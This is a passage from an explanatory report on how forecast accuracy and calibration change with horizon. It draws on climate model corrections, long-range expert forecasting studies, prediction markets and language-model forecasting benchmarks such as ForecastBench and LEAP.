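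The corrected probabilities were closer to the stand-in truth in all 21 regions for at least some seasons, and the improvement was greater in June–August than in December–February. The largest improvement, a 34% reduction in the distance from the stand-in truth, was for dry summers around the Mediterranean, where the coarse version had projected far more drying than the fine one. Matsueda and colleagues describe the overall gains as modest but consistent.

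The improvement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers used the stand-in truth to decide how much of the full correction to apply. For each region and event, they chose the amount, from none to all of it, that brought the projection closest to that truth. Since they could choose none, the result could never be worse than the uncorrected projection. A forecaster correcting a real projection must choose the amount before the truth is known.

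The amounts of correction the researchers chose are more informative. In June–August, the best amount was more than half of the full correction in most regions. Around the Mediterranean, it was the full correction for three of the four events and 90% of it for the other. In December–February, the best amount was zero for the Amazon and eastern North America, where the seasonal forecasts were already good. This pattern is roughly what the proposal implies. However, the researchers found no apparent connection between how unreliable a region's seasonal forecasts were and how much the correction helped, which one would expect to find if seasonal reliability explained the benefit.

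Some of the gains may have a simpler explanation, which is that the correction shrinks changes the coarse version had exaggerated. When the slope is below 1, the correction always pulls a probability towards one third, the frequency in the old climate, and so shrinks the projected change. If the coarse version tends to exaggerate changes, almost any shrinking would help, whether or not the amount came from seasonal forecasts. If it understated a change, shrinking would make the projection worse. One way to test whether the seasonal forecasts matter would be to swap the slopes between regions at random and see whether the corrections still worked as well.

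### Faults that a season can't reveal

The test covered only fast processes in the atmosphere. Matsueda and colleagues gave both versions of the model the same sea temperatures and sea ice, so neither version simulated how the ocean would respond to a warmer climate. They acknowledge that testing the slower ocean processes would require models that also simulate the ocean. The test also used one version of the model as a stand-in for the real climate, and the two versions may share errors that a comparison with the real climate would reveal.

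Seasonal hindcasts, however many are checked, reveal little about whether a model represents slow processes correctly. The deep ocean takes centuries to warm, and large ice sheets take at least as long to respond. Both hardly change over three months, so a model with a badly wrong ice sheet can forecast next summer as well as one with a correct ice sheet, even though its error grows over decades.

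For the processes they cover, short-range checks have the advantage that a model's errors are less likely to cancel out, because the effects of different processes are easier to tell apart over the first hours of a forecast. Over a longer period, however, errors can cancel. In lecture slides, Palmer points out that a model can reproduce the climate of the twentieth century because two of its errors cancel, for example if flaws in its clouds and its air movements have opposite effects on temperature. Palmer (2010), in *On the seamless prediction of weather and climate*, lists six-hour weather forecasts among the ways to narrow estimates of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide.

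The equivalent of the 2008 proposal for an AI forecaster of world events would be to measure the slope on one-month questions and shrink five-year probabilities by the same factor. This could correct a general tendency to exaggerate, but not small errors in hazard rates that compound over the years. The user would still need to know the five-year base rate.

### Correcting each lead time separately

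Where outcomes exist at long lead times, forecasters can fit a correction for each lead time instead of reusing one from shorter lead times. Buizza and Leutbecher did this for average errors when they measured the forecast skill horizon, but a forecast's uncertainty may need correcting as well.

Jewson, Doblas-Reyes and Hagedorn, in *The Assessment and Calibration of Ensemble Seasonal Forecasts*, corrected both for forecasts of sea temperature in the eastern tropical Pacific, a standard indicator of El Niño. They used hindcasts from ECMWF and the French weather service, Météo-France, with nine members each. The hindcasts started four times a year from 1958 to 2001, which gave 176 cases at each lead time from one to six months. For every lead time they fitted two equations:

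corrected temperature = α + β × ensemble average,

corrected uncertainty = γ + δ × ensemble spread.

The number α removes a constant error, and β shrinks or stretches the forecast's departures from normal. If β is 0, the ensemble average is useless and climatology should replace it. δ shows whether the ensemble spreads out more when its error is larger. If δ is 0, the spread doesn't help identify which forecasts deserve more confidence, and γ sets the same uncertainty for all of them.

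In both models, the ensemble average still helped predict the temperature after six months, although ECMWF's needed more correction at longer lead times. The spread stopped being useful for distinguishing more certain forecasts from less certain ones much sooner, after two months for ECMWF and four for Météo-France. In medium-range forecasts of up to ten days, both the average and the spread were informative throughout.

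At the longer lead times, Jewson and colleagues recommend ignoring the spread and estimating the uncertainty from past errors at the same lead time, which requires a record of those errors. With all 176 cases, they detected a little useful information in ECMWF's second-month spread. When they split the cases by starting season, with 44 in each group, they could no longer find it. A 44-year record is long for seasonal forecasting, but anyone correcting forecasts made 40 years ahead has only about one such period to learn from.

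### Correcting projections 40 to 50 years ahead

O'Reilly, Befort and Weisheimer (2020), in *Calibrating large-ensemble European climate projections using observational data*, took correction methods of this kind from forecasts of weeks to seasons and applied them to projections for the next 40 to 50 years. They calculated new correction values, rather than reusing those from the shorter forecasts, by comparing the climate models with observations from 1920 to 2016. That period is long enough to include some of the warming that the models are meant to project.

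They used two large ensembles, with 40 runs of an American climate model and 99 runs of a German one. All the runs of a model have the same greenhouse gas emissions but different natural ups and downs, so the average over many runs is a good estimate of the response to the emissions alone. The simplest correction was

corrected projection = b × ensemble average + random variation of constant size.

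If b is 0.8, a projected warming of 2 degrees becomes 1.6. O'Reilly and colleagues chose b and the size of the random variation to give the best CRPS over the observed period. Two other, more elaborate methods gave almost indistinguishable results, including one that let the uncertainty change over time with the ensemble's spread.

The researchers tested the corrections by treating each of 39 other climate models in turn as the real world. They fitted the corrections to that model's climate up to 2016 and checked the corrected projections against its later years, up to 2060. The corrections generally improved the projections, and did so more when the researchers corrected the part of each change that came from shifts in air pressure patterns separately from the rest. Temperature projections for Europe became more accurate and more reliable, but projections of rain and snow generally remained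 fairly unreliable.

Fitting the correction to real observations lowered both ensembles' projections of warming in Europe and increased their uncertainty. The two ensembles also agreed much more closely, though some of that agreement is automatic because the correction pulls both towards the same observations. The correction also assumes that a model that overstated the response to greenhouse gases in the past will overstate it by the same factor in future. The 39 stand-in worlds test this assumption more widely than a single model could, but all of them are climate models and may share errors about how the real climate will behave.

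The comparison with seasonal forecasts suggests that a correction method from short-range forecasting can help at long range only if the data used to fit it contain the slow change being predicted. Correcting a temperature projection works because a century of observations contains a clear warming trend, against which b can be estimated. The trend in European rainfall is much harder to separate from natural variation.

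### Emergent constraints

Climate scientists also look for features of today's climate related to long-term change. Suppose that climate models with larger year-to-year swings in temperature also project more warming by 2100. Scientists can then measure the real swings and keep the projections from the models that match them. They call this an emergent constraint, because the relationship emerges from comparing many models and isn't built into any one of them.

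This is another way to link the short range to the long range, but the relationship has to hold in the real world as well as across the models. A relationship can easily appear by chance when there are few models and many features to try. With six models, a correlation of about 0.81 is enough to pass the usual significance test, and someone who tries 20 unrelated features has a 64% chance of finding at least one that passes. A physical explanation makes a chance result less likely, but a better test is whether the relationship reappears in models built after it was proposed.

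Hegerl, Ballinger and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Consistent Observational Constraints in Climate Predictions and Projections*, tried a related check on models from CMIP6, the international comparison of climate models that supplied the IPCC's 2021 report. They studied the North Atlantic south of Greenland. In earlier work, how realistically a model represented the layers of lighter and heavier water there affected how likely it was to project a sudden collapse of the Atlantic's main current system. This suggested that the layering could help narrow long-term projections.

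Hegerl and colleagues tested whether the models with more realistic layers also made better forecasts of sea surface temperature up to ten years ahead. They compared hindcasts from seven systems with observations since 1960. More realistic layers were strongly associated with better forecasts for the first five years, and less strongly for years six to ten. The researchers excluded one system that had trouble with its starting conditions, which left only six data points, and they caution that the relationship is not robust.

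They also tested how much each model's North Atlantic temperature varies when greenhouse gases stay constant. Models with more variation tended to make somewhat better forecasts, particularly in years six to ten, but this relationship was not robust across lead times either. If both results held up in a larger set of models, the feature that best predicts a model's forecast quality in the first five years would differ from the one that best predicts it in the next five.

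Past forecasting success can also depend on conditions that may not recur. Hegerl and colleagues point out that large volcanic eruptions helped make North Atlantic temperatures predictable in the hindcasts, because the models received the eruptions as inputs and eruptions affect the ocean for years. Projections of the coming decades generally include no eruptions, since nobody knows when they will happen. A model could therefore perform well in hindcasts by responding correctly to past eruptions and still be wrong about the slower influence of greenhouse gases.

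## What do human forecasts over years and decades show?

Evidence about long-range human judgement has to come from forecasts recorded years ago, because people can't fairly forecast events whose outcomes they remember. Many such forecasts exist, but most are of little use for measuring calibration.

### Why older forecasts teach little

In a 2019 review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser looked for past forecasts made at least ten years ahead to find out how accurate such forecasts tend to be. He learned very little from them and gave seven reasons why.

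Many long-range forecasts are too vague to score. For example, a 1964 forecast was that "reliable" weather forecasts would arrive between 1972 and 1988, but it included no threshold for accuracy. Others are precise, but the data needed to check them are missing or inconsistent. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, which makes calibration hard to judge. If half their predictions came true, they were well calibrated if they had been 50% sure of each one, but overconfident if they had been 90% sure. There is rarely a simple reference forecast for comparison, so nobody can tell whether the predictions were difficult. The forecasters often had little incentive to be accurate, since nobody had a firm plan to check. Few studies can show why one method did better than another. The old questions may also differ from the ones people want to forecast now.

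The missing probabilities are the most serious problem here, because calibration can't be measured without them. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 predictions about the technology of 2020 from works published around the 1990s, including a novel. Ten senior scientists working for the US Army graded the predictions, and Kott and Perconti judged the overall accuracy to be quite high. But where a source had said that a technology was possible if research went well, Kott and Perconti reworded the prediction to say that the technology would exist. This made the predictions easier to grade but removed the forecasters' stated uncertainty.

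Kott and Perconti also describe two earlier studies. Fye and colleagues (2013) counted a technology forecast as successful if the error in its date was at most 30% of the forecast's horizon. About 38% of forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, but only 14% did at longer ones, even though the test allowed larger errors for longer forecasts (six years either way for a 20-year forecast, compared with a year and a half for a five-year one). Albright (2002) checked forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of those on computers and communications were correct, but fewer than half were in every other field, so accuracy differed by field even at the same horizon.

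### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years on

Tetlock and colleagues avoided several of these problems by asking for numerical probabilities of precisely defined events. Thirteen forecasters took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. In both years, they estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and test a weapon within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. To keep the questions from being too easy, the researchers left out hopeless candidates such as Iceland.

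Over 25 years, five of the 42 nuclear questions (12%) and nine of the 40 border questions (23%) resolved yes. The table compares the Brier scores of experts who had specialised in the subject, well-educated non-experts, and a forecast that always states the base rate.

| Subject | Horizon | Base rate | Score from stating the base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
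| Nuclear weapons | 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The error grew 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Rising base rates don't explain the difference, because outcome uncertainty increased by about 0.08 between 5 and 25 years in both subjects. The border forecasters lost more of their skill. It was about a third at 5 and 10 years but little more than a tenth at 25. The nuclear experts had a skill of about two-thirds at 10 years and still had about half at 25. (Their five-year skill is impossible to judge, since only one question had ended in a yes by then.)

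Expertise helped only with nuclear weapons. At 25 years, nuclear experts gave an average probability of 72% to the candidates that went on to declare and test weapons and 9% to the rest, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. For borders, experts gave 37% to the changes that happened and 14% to those that did not, and non-experts did slightly better, with 41% and 14%. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, whereas nobody has comparably firm principles for predicting border changes. The result fits the meliorist expectation that knowledge which helps at short range will slow the decline in accuracy at long range, but with only two subjects it could be a coincidence.

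Calibration held up better than skill. On nuclear weapons, the calibration error was 0.002 for experts and 0.003 for non-experts. On borders, it was 0.002 for both groups. These errors correspond to a typical gap of about five percentage points between forecast and frequency. But the figures pool the three horizons, which can hide errors at any one of them. The average forecasts at each horizon give a rough check. For nuclear weapons, they were 2 points too high at 5 years, about right at 10 years and 6 points too high at 25 years, when forecasters expected about 18% of the candidates to succeed and 12% did. For borders, they were 3 points too low at 5 years, 1 point too low at 10 years and 3 points too low at 25 years.

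The low calibration error is also less impressive than it looks, because 65% of the answers were zero. Forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and the researchers told them to round down to zero if a chance was closer to zero than to 10%. If 3% of the events given a zero then happened, those answers would add only 0.65 × 0.03², or about 0.0006, to the calibration error, even though the forecasters had called the events virtually impossible. The results therefore show mainly that people could recognise very unlikely changes. They are much weaker evidence about whether events given a 60% chance in a 25-year forecast happen about 60% of the time.

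The sample of events is also smaller than it seems. The five nuclear successes are only three distinct ones, because Pakistan and North Korea each appeared in both surveys. India and Pakistan also tested weapons in the same year, 1998. Ethiopia accounts for three of the nine border changes. The main statistical comparison of experts with non-experts on nuclear weapons used 126 scores from 42 questions, each counted at three horizons, so the evidence is weaker than the reported p-value below 0.001 implies. Only 4 forecasters in 1988 and 11 in 1997 counted as nuclear experts, and they spent about a minute on each country.

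A single different event could also have changed the ranking. In 1997 the experts put the chance that nuclear weapons would be used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the non-experts put it at 13%. No nuclear weapons were used, so the experts scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if they had been used by 2007, the experts would have had the worse Brier score, 0.85 against 0.73. Nobody can tell from a single outcome whether the experts judged the risk better or were lucky.

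### Do people underestimate accumulating risk?

The forecasters gave probabilities at three horizons for each event, so Tetlock and colleagues could check whether those probabilities were consistent with each other. If an event has a 20% chance in each five-year period, compounding gives 36% over 10 years and 67% over 25. Adding the chances would give 40% and 100%.

The forecasters raised their probabilities as the horizon lengthened, by an average of 4 points from 5 to 10 years and another 8 points from 10 to 25 years. Their later forecasts were on average 8 points away from the compounded figures and 10 points away from the sums. But most forecasts that started at 10% or more rose too slowly to match compounding. The researchers think people stayed too close to their first number. The nuclear experts, who were also the most accurate group, came closest to compounding.

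Forecasts that rise more slowly than the formula aren't necessarily mistaken, however, because hidden differences between countries would make the hazard rate fall over time. More compounding would have worsened the average 25-year nuclear forecast, which was already too high, but improved the border forecasts, which were slightly too low. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the risk of border changes may vary over time but doubt that this explains the slow rise in the forecasts for 1997 to 2022.

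### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute designed a larger study partly to test whether short-range accuracy is evidence of long-range accuracy. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Some questions were about the next few years and others about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

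Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both far outperformed educated members of the public. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and such rules predict both well. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

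Participants also shared many of their errors. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7% chance to the results AI systems achieved on four benchmarks, and experts gave 24.6%. Both groups expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper by 2024 than it did. Four questions about AI progress are therefore far from independent tests of a forecaster.

The institute then compared each person's accuracy on the resolved questions with their beliefs about risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so people who had forecast well in the short run were about as worried about the long run as those who had forecast badly.

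The study compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their beliefs about 2100, and nobody yet knows which of those beliefs are accurate, so it can't show whether short-run accuracy predicts long-run accuracy. Suppose the true risk of some catastrophe is 5%. All the good short-range forecasters say 5%, while half of the poor ones say 1% and the other half say 9%. Both groups average 5%, so short-run accuracy has no correlation with the size of the risk estimate, even though the good forecasters are much more accurate at long range too.

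Noise could also hide a real relationship. A score based on 38 questions, many with shared errors, is a rough measure of ability. If only a quarter of the variation in those scores reflected lasting differences in ability, a true correlation of 0.3 with a long-range belief would appear as about 0.15, which is about the smallest correlation that would be statistically significant with 169 people. The tournament therefore gives little help in choosing whose view of 2100 to trust, and it leaves open whether accuracy carries over to long-range forecasts.

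People may forecast differently when they don't expect to learn the outcome soon. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones. The researchers think this is consistent with people looking for evidence that confirms their views when they are less likely to be embarrassed by the result. But people's theories can also agree about the next two years and disagree about the next eighty, so the pattern doesn't prove that anyone was careless.

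The questions that resolve in 2030 will provide the missing comparison between the same people's accuracy at about two years and at about eight. Some cover the same quantities as the earlier questions, such as the cost of hydrogen and the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air, which removes part of the difference between short and long questions. But the 2030 questions all share one end date, and the same surprises will probably affect some of them. Other questions may barely separate superforecasters from experts. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. If he does not, their Brier scores on this question will differ by only 0.008.

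### Why long questions can look easier than short ones

Public forecasting websites have far more forecasts than these studies, and at first sight their data suggest that forecasts are more accurate when they look further ahead. In a study for Rethink Priorities, Charles Dillon examined 47,548 forecasts on PredictionBook, a site where hobbyists record and score their predictions. The Brier score was 0.162 for forecasts less than a year ahead and 0.140 for those more than five years ahead.

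When long-range forecasts score better than short-range ones, the reason is probably that people ask different questions at different horizons. Suppose forecasters give a 95% chance that France will still be in the European Union in five years, and a 50% chance to each candidate in a close election two months away. If France stays, the five-year forecast gets a Brier score of 0.0025 and the two-month forecast gets 0.25, where lower is better. The long-range forecast looks a hundred times better because its question was easier. Accuracy on each question still improves over time if, shortly before the outcomes, forecasters have moved to 99% on France and 60% on the eventual winner.

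niplav, in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, made both comparisons on data from PredictionBook and Metaculus. Across all PredictionBook forecasts, a longer horizon went with slightly better scores. On Metaculus it went with slightly worse ones, but both correlations were only 0.02 in size. When niplav compared whole questions, those that stayed open longer had slightly better scores on PredictionBook, while Metaculus showed no clear relationship. But comparing early and late forecasts on the same question generally gave the expected result on both sites, with the later forecasts more accurate. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

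Neither comparison directly measures what happens when a forecaster moves from one-month questions to five-year ones. Comparing different questions mixes the effects of time horizon and subject. Comparing forecasts on the same question avoids that problem, but the later forecasts may benefit from news that has nearly settled the answer. A fairer test would use the same kinds of question with several fixed deadlines, as Tetlock and colleagues did.

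Estimates of how far ahead forecasts become useless depend heavily on assumptions. niplav fitted two curves to a fuller set of Metaculus data and got an estimate of about two years from one and less than six months from the other.

Muehlhauser's review for Open Philanthropy includes more hopeful accuracy figures from the Good Judgment Project, the research tournament that first identified superforecasters. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were roughly no better than chance at favoring the right answer, while superforecasters were much better than chance and about as accurate as they were at 125 days. Superforecasters' skill may have declined slowly, or the questions in the 375-day figure may have been easier, since only questions open for more than a year could be included. We can also infer little about calibration from these figures, because they measure only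 whether forecasts were on the right side of 50%.

### Did events happen less often than people expected?

Rethink Priorities found a clearer pattern in calibration. On both sites, events happened less often than people had forecast, and the difference grew with the horizon. Dillon took PredictionBook users with at least 25 forecasts and fitted a straight-line correction for each horizon to half of the data. The formulas convert stated probabilities as follows:

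| Time to resolution | A forecast of 80% becomes | A forecast of 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 74% | 45% |
| 1–3 years | 62% | 35% |
| 3–5 years | 63% | 36% |
| More than 5 years | 58% | 32% |

A correction learned from the first row would leave most of the long-range error uncorrected. But these figures are rough. When Dillon applied the corrections to the other half of the data, only the forecasts looking less than a year ahead looked well calibrated.

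One possible explanation is that people neglect base rates and give too much weight to possibilities that sound plausible. Forecasters who ignore hidden differences in risk would also expect too many events at long range. But the way the data define the horizon could produce the same pattern even if everyone forecast perfectly.

The horizon here is the time until a question resolved. A question can resolve early if the event happens, but it stays open until the deadline if the event doesn't. Suppose 100 events each have a 50% chance of happening within five years, at a constant rate, and a forecaster correctly says 50% for all of them. About 13 happen in the first year. The questions that resolve within that year all resolve yes, and the 50 that last the full five years all resolve no. The forecaster therefore looks far too cautious at short range and far too bold at long range, although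 every forecast was right. Real data also include many questions with short deadlines, so the distortion would be smaller, but it could account for some of the pattern in the table.

Questions that are still open can cause the opposite bias. A question about whether something will happen by 2040 can have resolved by now only if the event has happened or become impossible. Grouping questions by their original deadline and waiting until every question in a group has resolved avoids both problems.

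### Recession forecasts up to a year ahead

For half a century, economists in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters have estimated the chance that the economy will shrink in the current quarter and in each of the next four. Dimitriadis and colleagues examined the average forecast for 195 quarters between 1971 and 2019, 16% of which saw the economy shrink. The forecasts were reasonably well calibrated at every horizon, but those made four quarters ahead had virtually no power to distinguish the quarters when the economy shrank from the rest.

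The researchers also compared the average with one frequent participant over 61 quarters. In that sample, always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.177.

| Quarters ahead | Average forecast: discrimination | Average forecast: Brier score | Average forecast: skill | One forecaster: Brier score | One forecaster: skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.104 | 0.118 | 0.33 | 0.143 | 0.19 |
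| 2 | 0.075 | 0.144 | 0.19 | 0.207 | −0.17 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.177 | 0.00 | 0.212 | −0.20 |

Four quarters ahead, the average forecast resembles those of the earlier forecaster who gave every five-year question a 40% chance. The individual economist did worse than the base rate after only two quarters, so the average's good calibration didn't extend to every forecaster included in it. One economist's record is little evidence about the others, but the comparison is a reason not to treat a group's calibration as evidence about one of its members.

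Economists forecasting a year ahead could barely distinguish years that would have a recession from years that wouldn't, while experts on nuclear proliferation still had considerable skill when forecasting 25 years ahead.

### What do prediction-market prices show?

Prediction markets, where a contract pays a dollar if an event happens, produce probabilities at every horizon until the event is over. Page and Clemen showed in 2013 that the calibration of market prices depends on the time left. According to *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), they found that the favorite–longshot bias is worse when more time is left. This bias makes likely events too cheap and unlikely ones too expensive, so prices sit too close to 50%.

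*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* found the same pattern on the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket. It describes the error with a slope b:

log-odds of the event = b × log-odds implied by the price.

A slope of 1 means that prices are the right distance from 50%, and a slope above 1 means that they are too close to it. A political contract trading at 70 cents a week before its question resolved corresponded to a probability of about 83%, which implies a slope of about 1.9. By the same formula, a price of 30 cents would correspond to about 17%. In every subject, the slope was higher at long horizons.

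*Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) grouped trades in sports markets by the time left before settlement and found that the relationship between price and how often the outcome occurred changed systematically as settlement approached. A single correction for all trades would not account for this change.

Part of the long-range error may arise because markets tie up traders' money. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) explains that if money in the market earns no return, informed traders give up more income the longer they wait. If they could earn 4% a year elsewhere, a dollar in five years is worth 82 cents today, so they won't pay more than that for a contract certain to pay a dollar then. They also won't pay more than 82 cents to bet against an impossible event, so the price of a bet on that event can stay at 18 cents. Anyone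 who reads these prices as probabilities would infer 82% and 18%, although the traders have no doubt about either outcome.

But interest can't explain the political prices. At 4% a year, tying up a dollar for a week costs less than a tenth of a cent, and the gap was 13 points. Over two years, the cost is about 7.5 cents. The same paper reports that an earlier model of the bias, extended to two years, implies errors of more than 30 points for events with true chances of 5% and 95%, and calls this implausibly large. So a curve that describes market errors well over short periods can give implausible results over longer ones.

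Badly calibrated market prices can still contain useful information. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) cites work by Berg and colleagues in which election markets beat polls over long horizons, and notes that this does not guarantee calibration at every price. The markets' errors also differ from those on PredictionBook, where long-range forecasts were too high across the scale, so both an 80% and a 30% needed lowering. In the markets, high prices need raising and low prices need lowering, so no single rule for adjusting human forecasts as the horizon lengthens would fit both.

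### Does calibration training carry over to long horizons?

People can practise calibration on questions with immediate answers, and some studies find that practice in one subject improves calibration in another. But no experiment seems to have trained people on quickly resolving questions and then scored them on forecasts years ahead. Tetlock and colleagues cite improvements of 8–12% from training forecasters and 25–40% from selecting superforecasters, but both figures come from short-range forecasting.

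PredictionBook provides indirect evidence. Rethink Priorities measured overconfidence as the percentage of the way each group's forecasts would have to move towards 50% to get the best possible Brier score. It was 48% for people who made a single forecast and 6% for those who made more than 100. Practice may explain this large difference, but people who forecast badly may also give up sooner. Among the regular users, overconfidence was 7.0% in their first 50 forecasts and 7.9% in their last 50. Their results improved relative to other people's on the same questions, however, so they may have moved on to harder questions.

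On forecasts more than a year ahead, even experienced users, with over 100 forecasts, expected too many events to happen, although some of this error may again come from grouping questions by when they resolved. If the error is real, training people only to be less confident could make some of their forecasts worse. Dillon's correction for horizons over five years lowers a 30% forecast to 15%, whereas a forecaster who has learned to move towards 50% would raise it.

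## What do AI results at different horizons show?

Few studies of language models report separate results for each horizon. Most of these studies stop at two or three months, and those with longer horizons use historical data. Models that forecast weather or other time series are easier to test at longer horizons because new outcomes arrive constantly.

### Falling accuracy and worsening calibration

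Accuracy normally falls as the horizon lengthens, even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. Suppose half of the events in a set happen. A week ahead, the evidence justifies forecasts of 80% and 20%, which have an average Brier score of 0.16. Three months ahead, it justifies only 65% and 35%. A forecaster who gives those probabilities scores 0.23 and is still calibrated. A forecaster who still gives 80% and 20% scores 0.25, the same as someone who always says 50%. About 0.07 of the increase from 0.16 to 0.25 comes from the questions getting harder and 0.02 from overconfidence, but a chart of Brier scores by horizon would show only the total.

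*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compares language models with the market at different times before the outcome, using Prophet Arena, a benchmark built on prediction-market questions. Both generally became more accurate as the outcome approached. Several models beat the market when much time was left, but the market overtook them near the end because it reacted faster to news. The paper suggests that language models are good at combining broad background knowledge when the evidence is noisy. The market may also be easier to beat at long range, since prices on other exchanges were too close to 50% when an outcome was far off. A model can beat such a market without being well calibrated.

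Calibration doesn't always look worse at longer horizons. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) tested a statistical model called DRF on US inflation up to 12 months ahead. The test measures accumulated evidence against calibration with an e-value, which would average no more than 1 if the forecasts were calibrated. For one-month forecasts, it reached about 10¹⁴. The forecast ranges were too wide, since inflation landed near the middle of them too often. At longer horizons, the e-values gave no evidence against calibration.

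However, the long-horizon samples were very small. A second, simpler test gave p-values of 0.004 at one month, 0.057 at three, 0.098 at six and 0.154 at twelve. The rising p-values could mean that calibration improved at longer horizons, or only that there was less evidence with which to detect miscalibration. Year-ahead forecasts made one month apart overlap by eleven months, so even a long list of them contains few independent cases.

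### ForecastBench questions at 7, 30 and 90 days

In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Kevin Murphy (2026) tested a forecasting system on two past rounds of ForecastBench, from October and November 2025. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, searches for evidence in up to ten steps. At each step it updates a probability and a written summary of the evidence for and against. The system then combines five independent attempts.

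On 200 dataset questions, with 591 outcomes at 7, 30 and 90 days, the system's Brier score was 0.139. A reference forecast that gave the base rate for each kind of question scored 0.174, so the system's skill was 0.20. On 200 market questions, with horizons from a week to five months, the system scored 0.026 and the market price scored 0.034, a difference that could be due to chance.

Murphy pools the three dataset horizons, so these scores can't show whether skill or calibration declined between one week and three months. ForecastBench's leaderboard, which Murphy reproduces as it stood in April 2026, likewise has columns for dataset, market and overall scores but none for horizon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) explains that about 50 days of forecasts are needed to estimate a model's overall score reliably, but that score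 can be reliable without measuring performance at horizons of a year.

The system makes little allowance for horizon. Its final correction for overconfidence varies by data source but not by horizon. Its trend model for share prices and economic statistics assumes the same typical error at every horizon, and Murphy leaves improving this to future work. Share prices move roughly at random, so their typical change is about 3.6 times as large over 90 days as over 7, and a single error estimate can't fit both. This probably does limited harm to the share price forecasts, because the system gives the trend model very little weight there.

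The language model gets one instruction about horizon: "Your uncertainty should INCREASE with forecast horizon." This is good advice for most questions but wrong for some in the test. For example, ForecastBench includes questions on whether a French weather station will be warmer on a later date than on the day of the forecast. At Mont-de-Marsan the average temperature on 26 October 2025 was 11.7 °C. It was warmer a week later but colder in late November and late January. The January forecast should be the most confident of the three, because winter is colder than autumn. A year ahead, the season is the same again and no longer helps, so the question gets easier as the horizon lengthens and then gets harder.

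The temperature questions, which make up 119 of the 591 outcomes, also don't measure a language model's calibration, because the system answers them from past temperatures at the same time of year. It uses this method because Murphy found that the model struggled with seasonal data.

The system's scores varied greatly by subject. It scored about 0.25 on share prices, no better than always saying 50%, but about 0.03 on questions about facts listed in Wikipedia. Many of the Wikipedia questions were easy because such facts rarely change within three months. Twenty of them asked whether a vaccine would exist for some disease that lacked one, and no such vaccine existed by the deadline. Another five asked whether a swimmer would still hold a world record, and the answer was yes each time.

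The base rates Murphy used as a reference, 99% for swimming records and 0% for vaccines, are excellent forecasts for the next few weeks but could be very poor at the ten-year horizon that Karger and colleagues included in the benchmark. A good score on these questions at 90 days mostly shows that the forecaster knows the answers change slowly.

The 591 outcomes are also far from independent. Each question contributes about three of them, some questions appear in both rounds, and temperatures at the French stations have an average correlation of 0.93. Even if Murphy had split the score by horizon, each horizon's score would have been based on fewer separate events than its number of outcomes suggests.

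### Overconfidence at 7, 30 and 60 days

*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct sign that calibration worsens with horizon. It compares two ways of turning the same evidence into a forecast. In the ordinary method, a language model reads all the evidence at once and answers. In the LEAP method, the model looks at one piece of evidence at a time and judges how strongly it supports each possible answer. A fixed formula based on Bayes' rule then combines those judgements with a base rate.

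Chen and colleagues ran the two methods on 60 tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, and measured how far each method's confidence in its favoured answer exceeded how often that answer was right. This overconfidence averaged 32 percentage points for the ordinary method and 15 for LEAP. When they split the tasks by horizon, the difference between the methods grew from 13.3 points at 7 days to 23.3 points at 60 days. They conclude that the ordinary method keeps committing firmly to one answer as the evidence becomes more indirect, while LEAP becomes more cautious.

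That explanation is plausible, but the published figures for each horizon are only differences between the methods. The gap would have widened by the same amount if the ordinary method's overconfidence had been 30 points at both horizons while LEAP's fell from 16.7 to 6.7. The ordinary method must still have been overconfident by at least 23.3 points at 60 days, because the gap was 23.3 points and this measure can't be negative for LEAP.

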